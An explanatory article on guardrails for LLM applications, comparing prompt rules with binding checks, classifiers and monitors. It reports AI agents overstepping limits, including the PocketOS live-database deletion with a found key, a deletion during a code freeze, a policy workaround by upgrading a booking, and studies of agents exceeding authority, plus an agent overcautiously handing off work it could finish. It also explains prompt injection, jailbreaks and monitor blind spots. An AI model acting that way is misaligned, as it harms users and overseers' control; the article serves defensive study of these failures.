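# Technical guardrails for LLM applications: how they enforce safety rules and how they are verified

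## How an LLM application works and where a rule can be enforced

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is the ordinary software around such a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant, or a search tool for a company's files. Its developers usually want it to follow certain rules, such as never showing one customer's data to another or paying a refund that company policy forbids. They can write a rule into the text the model receives and rely on the model to follow it. They can also build a guardrail, which is a check that the main model does not control. The application acts on the result of this check whatever the model outputs.

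The choice matters most when the application can take actions, because many of them are hard to undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an LLM agent as a system in which the model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robot actions. A tool call is a structured request from the model for the application to run a function, such as one that cancels a booking.

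### One request to an airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a fictional airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the airline and prints its policy in full. Suppose a passenger writes to this airline's agent to cancel a reservation and get a refund.

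1. The application puts the system prompt, text in which the developer instructs the model, ahead of the conversation. For the airline agent this is the company policy itself, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also reproduces. It covers who may cancel, how many bags fly free and when to pass a customer to a human. Nothing checks anything yet.
2. The passenger's message comes in. An input guardrail can screen it before the model processes it and turn away, say, requests that have nothing to do with flights.
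3. Many applications next search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. The test airline has no such step, but a real one might fetch the fare conditions for this ticket. A check can scan the fetched text, which outsiders may have written.
4. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and outputs either a message to the passenger or a tool call. A sensible early output here is a call to the lookup tool, which appears as get_reservation_details in the tool list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).
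5. The application runs the tool; the model only requests it. In the gap between request and execution, code, another model or a human can inspect the proposed call and stop it. The tool's own code can also refuse.
6. The tool's result joins the text and the model runs again. A check can screen the result too, since a web page or an email that a tool brings back may contain somebody else's instructions.
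7. After a few such rounds the agent asks the passenger for an explicit yes, requests the cancellation and writes a reply. An output guardrail can redact or withhold that reply, but by then the cancellation has gone through.

Rules from the same policy document end up in different places along this path. Yao and colleagues wrote some of them into the tools. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the booking fails. They left other rules to the model, which fills in how many bags the customer must pay for. They also included a warning in the policy text that the cancellation tool does not check the conditions for cancelling, such as whether the booking was made within the last 24 hours. A rule left to the model is a prompt instruction, which exists only as text in the model's input, and no other part of the application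 detects when the model's output breaks it.

Commercial toolkits let developers enforce rules at much the same points. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes guardrails on inputs, outputs and tools, plus a pause for human approval before sensitive actions, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. That is probably sufficient for an airline agent with about a dozen fixed tools. A coding agent is harder to check, because one call to run a script can open files and network connections that appear nowhere in the call. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the tool-call layer observe only the actions an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks at a lower level, where a running program makes system calls to request files or connections from the operating system.

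### Whether a rule binds, and what produces the verdict

A rule is binding if the application acts on the check's verdict regardless of what the main model outputs. This is true however the check reaches its verdict. A check can be statistical, using a trained model that outputs a probable answer, or it can use fixed logic, with code that always returns the same answer for the same facts and that a person can read line by line.

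| Mechanism | Binding? | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | No | The main model, statistically |
| Classifier (a model that scores text or activity for a category of harm) | Yes, if the application blocks on it | A score above or below a threshold |
| LLM judge (a second model that reviews the first one's input or actions) | Yes, if the application blocks on it | The second model, statistically, under its own prompt |
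| Rule monitor (code that checks each proposed tool call) | Yes | Fixed logic |
| Sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited files, network and credentials) | Yes | Fixed logic: the operating system or network grants access or does not |

The software company Red Hat has a design rule for tools that summarises the binding column: "the model is never the authority". The model may propose an action, but the surrounding software authorises it. How often models obey their prompts has to be measured, but even a very obedient model would not change the first row of the table.

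A binding check can still be wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews risky tool calls before they run, and a call that it rejects does not run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reviewer's error rates. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions, or about nine, in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The sample is small, but in those nine cases the agent did not need to overrule the check because the check had wrongly approved the action.

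Human approval is binding and fallible in the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, and the research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Although the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, the gap is very wide.

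Anthropic calls its reviewer a classifier, but it is built as an LLM judge. A written prompt determines what it blocks. The prompt has a fixed template with three slots where customers describe their trusted systems, the categories to block and the exceptions. OpenAI's example guardrail is simpler. It is a second agent instructed only to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework. In both cases, a rule in ordinary language is placed in a second model's prompt instead of the first's. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) objects that whoever can trick the underlying model can perhaps trick the one above it.

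Using a separate judge still helps, because it has a single job and the developer controls what reaches it. Anthropic strips out the agent's messages and all tool results, so the judge receives neither the agent's justifications nor any text that a stranger has planted in a web page. As a result, the judge sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, for example whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. *Tether* (2026) describes many production agents as relying on such a judge to review commands before execution.

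Whether a check binds also depends on how it is configured. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input check in the company's agent toolkit runs in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but tools may already have run when the check trips, unless developers switch to blocking mode. In a separate OpenAI guardrail library, according to its October 2025 documentation, an application carried on by default if a check failed to run. Claude Code scans tool results for planted instructions, but a hit only adds a warning to the agent's text, and the agent's next output may or may not reflect it, so the scan is not a guardrail by the definition above. A coding mistake can also make the application do the wrong thing even when the judge's verdict is right. OpenAI's two documentation pages both contain the homework example, but on one of them the condition is reversed, so the check trips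 on messages that are *not* about homework.

Some systems combine preset rules with an LLM's judgment. *AgentBouncer* checks system calls against a preset profile, which allows or denies the calls it covers. The rest go to an LLM, which assesses whether each is necessary and safe. Calls denied by either the profile or the LLM do not run.

### Missed harm and false alarm

Any check that allows or blocks actions can make two kinds of error. It can allow a harmful action (a missed harm, or false negative) or block a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). At the airline, a missed harm is giving a cancellation and refund to a customer who was not entitled to them, and a false alarm is refusing them to a customer who was.

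The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets pass. With a given model, lowering one tends to raise the other. The two-stage reviewer in Claude Code is an example. Its first stage, a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Anthropic then added a slower second stage that rechecks the calls the filter flagged. The false positive rate fell to 0.4%, and the false negative rate rose to the 17% above.

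Fixed logic has the same problem, although its errors come from the rule and not from a probabilistic guess. *Kairos* argues that whether an action is legitimate often depends on intentions that nobody can write down in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block an action must sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. For example, the airline's travel insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons. Code can confirm that a reservation has insurance, but deciding whether a passenger's story amounts to a health reason requires interpretation. A rule that ignores the story will either refuse some cancellations that are covered or allow some that are not.

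The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another route, and it calls in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Some tasks have no other route, however. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which formalised rules from the airline policy for a tool-call monitor, notes that a block can leave an agent stuck when its earlier actions have made it impossible to go back.

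### Accidents and attacks

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake, text planted by an outsider may have redirected it, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. The first two are accidents, the third is an attack, and in the fourth the model would count as an adversary inside the application.

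Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common attacks. In a jailbreak, a user crafts input to make a model produce what its rules or training forbid. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the application processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect if it sits in a document, email or web page that the application later fetches. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

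Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the single sequence of text in step 4. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two, but current models do not enforce one. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, which programmers learned to stop by sending the query and the user's data separately. No equally clean separation exists for LLMs, and the NCSC thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the NCSC prefers to describe an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without those privileges can manipulate into using them. The airline agent fits this description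 because it can cancel reservations and receives messages from strangers.

An error rate means something different for accidents than for attacks. A 1% miss rate lets through about one accident in a hundred, but an attacker can keep trying. With 300 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and real attackers learn from their failures. Test results therefore depend heavily on who supplied the cases. When the safety company Apollo Research built synthetic attacks to find auto mode's weak points, the reviewer missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

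### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced this problem half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Computers at the time had controls only "to contain accidents or errors". Their designers had not planned for a user with a legitimate account who set out to break in.

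Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every attempt by any program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. It must meet three demands:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
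- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

Anderson checked Honeywell's GCOS III operating system against these demands. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had broken into it.

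In an LLM application, whether a rule binds depends on whether its check is tamper-proof and always invoked. The size requirement concerns how the check reaches its verdict. An LLM judge can in principle be tamper-proof and always invoked, but it cannot meet the size requirement, because nobody can inspect billions of learned parameters and establish that the verdict will be right in every case. A short piece of rule-checking code can meet this requirement because it is small enough to inspect in this way.

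Current toolkits often fail even to invoke their checks every time. OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, its output guardrails run only for the last, and its tool guardrails do not cover the built-in tools for running shell commands and operating a computer. To prevent tampering, one of Claude Code's default rules forbids the agent from changing its own permission settings, but the judge enforces that rule, so the check partly depends on itself for protection.

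*Agenra* (2026) comes closer to Anderson's design. It checks tool calls with a small core written in Lean, a language in which programs can carry machine-checked proofs, and it requires that both the monitor and the path from the monitor to the tool be protected from modification. *Agenra* notes that even with these proofs, the application must describe its tools correctly, a compromised directory can supply a wrong address that the monitor accepts, and no monitor can enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. For example, the airline doesn't compensate regular members for a delay if they fly economy without insurance. If nobody adds that rule to the monitor's policy, the monitor will let the agent send them a certificate, even if its proof is correct.

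## How reliably models obey safety rules written in a prompt

Writing a safety rule in the prompt makes a model more likely to follow it. How much more likely depends on the model's training, the wording of the rule and the rest of the text the model receives. The application labels each message in that text with a role, such as system, user or tool, and the model's developer trains it to treat the roles differently.

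A rule can also be lost when an application condenses a long input to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue told an email agent to suggest deletions but not to delete anything without approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the input was condensed. The agent then started deleting emails.

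### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority among the sources of text. OpenAI's current order puts its own system message first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, then tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, Cᵢ is the set that the i-th source's instructions allow, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after applying the first i sources in order. Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ when that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ when it is empty. If a passenger asks the airline agent to reply in French, it does so because the policy permits it. If a passenger asks for a forbidden refund, the model should ignore the request because none of the remaining responses grants it.

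Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more common. Each exercise contains a high-priority rule that a short program can check, such as a ban on a certain word. A second model writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tries it on the model's current version and revises it, so the exercises get harder during training. Zheng and colleagues published a similar method in 2025 that used fixed attack messages. Some of OpenAI's exercises are harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the team left these out, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

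The training raised average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a harder test, 127 paid attackers could refine their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained model, although they tried more often against the trained model. The trained model won 66% of chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71% before training, and it was no better at resolving conflicts between system and developer messages. When Guo and colleagues then trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising.

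*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models followed lower-priority requests over higher-priority instructions. The broadest recent test is *IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the AI security company HiddenLayer, which ran 2,323 conflict scenarios on 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over instructions planted in a tool result in 69.6%. They passed more than 96% of comparable tests without a conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than general incompetence. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Some models handled one kind of conflict much better than the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% when the conflicting instruction came from the user but only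 61.2% when it came from a tool result.

Real applications may also have more sources of instructions than models are trained to rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of priority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels, including an added one for user settings, which makes ten pairs of levels whose instructions can conflict.

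### A policy document with nothing behind it

A ranking of sources determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. An agent with a long policy must also apply it correctly when nothing conflicts with it. He et al. measured how well agents do this to get a baseline for *Soteria*, their system of formally checked plans. They gave four models tools and a plain-language policy, with no mechanism to block tool calls. Separately, they turned the policy into specifications, which are rules precise enough for a program to check whether the agent followed them.

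For each model, the table shows the percentage of tasks it completed, the percentage it completed without breaking a specification (the safe success rate), and the percentage in which it broke no specification, whether or not it finished (conformance). Toolathlon is a benchmark of long office and programming tasks, and He and colleagues used 43 of them. Each model attempted each task once, with reasoning effort set to low where that setting was available.

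| Model, with the policy only as text | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 / 34 / 64 | 27.2 / 20.2 / 86.0 | 11.6 / 2.3 / 41.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 / 28 / 58 | 37.7 / 34.2 / 90.4 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 51.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 / 30 / 58 | 38.6 / 31.6 / 88.6 | 16.3 / 4.7 / 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 / 52 / 82 | 53.5 / 46.5 / 87.7 | 30.2 / 11.6 / 55.8 |

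On the airline tasks, Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, completed 32 of 50 and broke a specification in six of those 32. GPT-5.4-mini completed 24 and broke a specification in seven of its 24. Across five further runs, GPT-5.4-mini's conformance averaged 65.2% with a standard deviation of about five points, so its 18-point gap to Opus is probably not noise.

In retail, by contrast, Opus completed about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4-mini, but their conformance was almost the same. Conformance alone makes an agent that does little look better than it is, and Opus was often too cautious. It passed 23 customers to a human, including one after eleven lookups had given it everything it needed to make the exchange.

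Breaking a specification also does not always cause harm. Many of the Toolathlon violations are housekeeping lapses, such as writing a file without reading it back. An airline agent breaks a specification if it cancels a booking without calling the tool that checks for flights already flown, even if the passenger was entitled to cancel. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. The benchmark's scoring gave the run full credit, so its designers may have seen the upgrade as legitimate.

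Even so, a second group, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found similar rates in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. On airline and retail tasks without guardrails, conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 38%. Both groups were promoting their own enforcement systems and had a reason to want a poor baseline, but at least one of the failures was unambiguous. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it although the system prompt prohibited this.

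### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page records the event, and PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts that agree on the main facts.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without being told to. It used a key it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key carried authority over the whole account. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at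 the counter and no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Cursor's written rules told the agent never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. The agent deleted the volume without using git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it broke the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. A rule in ordinary language is supposed to cover such cases. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident at the software company Replit, in which an agent deleted a database during an explicit freeze on changes. That instruction was plainer, but the public record of the incident relies more heavily on one customer's posts.

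When asked to explain itself, the Cursor agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession. Live Science cautions that such text reflects patterns in training data and the conversation. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Crane also says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower keys existed but that the key-creation process did not make it obvious which to pick. Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours and allow it to be undone, as its website already did. That delay would have protected PocketOS regardless of how the rule was worded.

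### What prompts do well

A prompt rule takes one sentence to write and can be very effective. McCauley and colleagues ran the same 99 tests with a plain rule and with a version that added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The added clauses raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed a particular refusal, and the average fell to 85.0%, partly because a model had to produce that refusal to pass. A detailed warning in the system prompt helped less against instructions planted in tool results, raising compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%.

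Prompts can also include rules that nobody knows how to write as code. The models in the same study did best at keeping to permitted topics and attitudes, scoring 93.8%. One of their worst scores, 53.2%, was on a ban on calling any tools, which an application can enforce perfectly by not running the calls. It seems sensible to put rules about tone and judgement in the prompt and to enforce prohibitions on specific actions in the software.

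A guardrail needs to intervene less often when the model follows the rules more reliably. Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations on the airline tasks and GPT-5.4-mini committed 29, so a monitor would have had fewer calls to block with Opus and fewer chances to leave the agent stuck. Better training also makes the same prompt more effective. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained version of GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely in 0.7% of Guo and colleagues' tests, compared with 6.6% for the original, and it remained as helpful.

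### Whether better models will make guardrails unnecessary

Developers might eventually do without guardrails if models keep getting better at obeying prompts, but the evidence is mixed. GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions in 98.3% of McCauley and colleagues' tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result. Guo and colleagues found that extra safeguards that had helped the original GPT-5-Mini did little for the trained version, and some made it worse. Against the paid attackers, adding a second model to check the output still cut their success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%.

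Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on resisting planted instructions, but it also broke a specification in 18% of airline tasks and deleted PocketOS's database, without an attacker in either case. Resisting hostile text and staying within one's authority appear to be different skills, and the evidence of progress is much better for the first.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested the second directly. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases, each giving the agent both a permitted and a forbidden way to proceed. In one, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there. Four models, run inside three different agent programs, exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was higher under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than under malicious injections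 (23.5% against 17.6%). It ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and agent program, but SmarterArticles reports that it did not correlate with how many tasks an agent completed. The overall rate was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), though more reasoning lowered it for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it for Claude Sonnet 5. The low reasoning setting in He and colleagues' study is therefore unlikely to explain all of the violations there, although nobody has rerun those tasks at a higher setting. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, which may reflect easier tasks as well as better habits.

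*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each containing a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models completed far fewer tasks and overstepped in under 18% of runs, partly because an agent that gets little done has few opportunities to overstep. Among the capable models, size made no consistent difference. For example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters overstepped in 45% of runs and one with 397 billion in 43%.

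These rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that had drawn their trial models toward violations, and many of the limits were unwritten professional norms. When people audited 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. Neither study follows one family of models through several generations, so a large improvement in the next generation would be consistent with both. Newer models than the ones tested are already in use.

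Even a large improvement might not be enough for some rules. Suppose a model breaks the airline's cancellation rule once in a thousand requests, far less often than any model in the table broke a specification. An agent that handles 10,000 such requests a day would still break the rule about ten times. The airline could tolerate ten replies in the wrong tone, but perhaps not ten wrongful cancellations. A few lines of code can check when a customer made a booking. A guardrail that caught nine in ten of the remaining violations would leave one a day, provided it did not tend to fail on the same cases as the model.

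## Classifiers that screen what goes in and comes out

Developers usually use a classifier to enforce rules that depend on what a text means, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or preparation for a weapon. A few lines of code can't make that judgment, though they are enough for simpler checks like when a customer made a booking. Many classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models, and are often much smaller than the model they protect.

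### From a written policy to a working filter

Building a classifier starts with a list of what to block. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, sets out nine categories for a general-purpose guard model, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. One category, jailbreaks, applies only to what users write. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy, called a constitution, lists both permitted and forbidden content. For chemistry, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household products and school chemistry.

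Developers then need examples of both allowed and disallowed content, and they generate many of them with language models. The Qwen team assembled 1.19 million examples, some from human annotators and some synthetic. It supplied keywords for each category to vary the generated prompts. It took unsafe answers from a base model, which has not yet had safety training, because models with that training rarely write any. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write both questions and answers, then translated and rephrased this material and added a large pool of harmless conversations from contractors.

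A guard model can easily learn from these examples to treat ordinary words as suspicious. To prevent this, the Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". That pair teaches the model that "make" is harmless, but not how a harmful question about explosives differs from a harmless one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from Astroware AI, uses closer pairs. Its training data matches every harmful subcategory with harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent, for instance to journalism, teaching or medical care.

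To label the examples, the Qwen team had several of its models vote on each one and checked the results against a small set that people had labelled. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard model began to accept borderline texts that it had previously rejected. The team used this effect to identify borderline texts. It trained one model with additional safe examples and another with additional unsafe ones, then marked the texts on which they disagreed as "controversial". An application can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

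Developers usually fine-tune an existing language model on the labelled examples, continuing its training until it reproduces the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from the examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the written policy together with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy. This approach is slower and sometimes less accurate. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that its internal version of this approach used up to 16% of all compute in some launches. To reduce this load, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select what the reasoning model should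 review.

A bare verdict of "unsafe" hides how close the call was. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and developers can turn those probabilities into a score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9 and then weight each digit by its probability. If the model gives 70% to an 8 and 30% to a 3, the score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. They also ask how harmless the prompt is, reverse that scale and average the two results. The method needs no training. For a prompt P with score s(P) and a threshold τ, the decision is

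d(P) = 1 if s(P) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

When d(P) is 1, the application returns a fixed message and never runs the main model.

The threshold τ determines how the filter trades missed harm against false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer real chats. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates for a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had weight 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary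 traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they also mean that a student of computer security will trigger the filter more often than other users, which the list of forbidden categories doesn't show.

Sharma and colleagues set the threshold in an early version of Anthropic's system to favour safety, and the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Their improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

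When a text scores above the threshold, the application can block it, log it, send it to a human or pass it to a stricter check. The guardrail can fail at this step even when the classifier works. During Anthropic's tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### Open guard models

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for guard models that anyone can download. *Opir* (2026) describes the 2023 original as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Its prompt contained a policy with six categories, and it output a verdict of safe or unsafe. Developers could in principle replace the categories by editing the prompt, but *Opir* notes that in practice new categories require either careful work on the prompt or further fine-tuning.

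Later guard models mostly keep this design but differ in the policy, the text they screen and the form of the verdict.

| Guard model | Policy | What it screens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 6 categories | Prompts and answers | Safe or unsafe, with the category |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | 9 categories | Prompts and answers, with a version for answers in progress | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with the category |
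| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | Any policy the developer writes | Prompts, answers or whole chats | A classification with the reasoning behind it |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (2026) | 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories | Prompts only | A verdict with the policy concerned |

Training sets have also grown, largely because models can now write the examples. Figures in *ExpGuard* (2026) for WildGuard, a 2024 guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, add up to about 87,000 examples. HaloGuard's collection has 1.26 million, including test examples.

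Most guard models have between one and nine billion parameters. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), they need a graphics processor because a check takes seconds on an ordinary processor. Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard also come in versions with under a billion parameters. *Opir* describes even smaller models, with about 300 million parameters, that need less computing power but lose some coverage and accuracy.

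### Judging an answer together with its question

An input classifier examines the user's message before the main model runs. Blocking a message at this point takes little compute, and the user has not yet seen any output that would need to be retracted. However, the classifier has to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be harmful, and developers disagree about borderline questions. The Qwen team found that some public test sets label such questions safe, apparently on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly, while others label them unsafe. Labels for answers were more consistent across the test sets.

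An output classifier examines the response the user would receive. It complements the input check because it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues found that an input classifier reduced the success rate of a sample of attack attempts from about 14% to 2%, and that adding an output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%.

An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. "Yes, you can mix those two" is harmless advice about paint but possibly dangerous advice about cleaning products, and the classifier receives the same words in both cases. An input classifier does not solve the problem either, because asking whether two cleaning products are safe to mix is reasonable.

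*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's first system, replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Some harmful exchanges had passed both classifiers because the harm was visible only when the question and answer were read together. The exchange classifier scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the main model produces it, using the whole conversation so far as context. The team's existing input classifier could do this without special training. The rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by more than half, but compute rose by 50% because a larger model now had to process the answers.

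### Stopping an answer midway

Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still generating it. A classifier that needs the complete answer would either delay the display or produce its result after the user had read the text. A streaming classifier updates its score after each token, or every few tokens, and the application stops the answer once the score passes the threshold, although the user still has the text that appeared before then.

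This creates a problem in training, because labels usually describe whole answers and a streaming classifier has to score beginnings. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, from each beginning, whether the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

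Here pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the team added to stabilize training, and λ sets its weight. During training, the team gradually replaced each token's own probability with the highest probability so far. This matches how the classifier is used, because the application doesn't resume an answer after stopping it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a more recent streaming guard, StreamGuard, which also gives every beginning of an answer a risk score.

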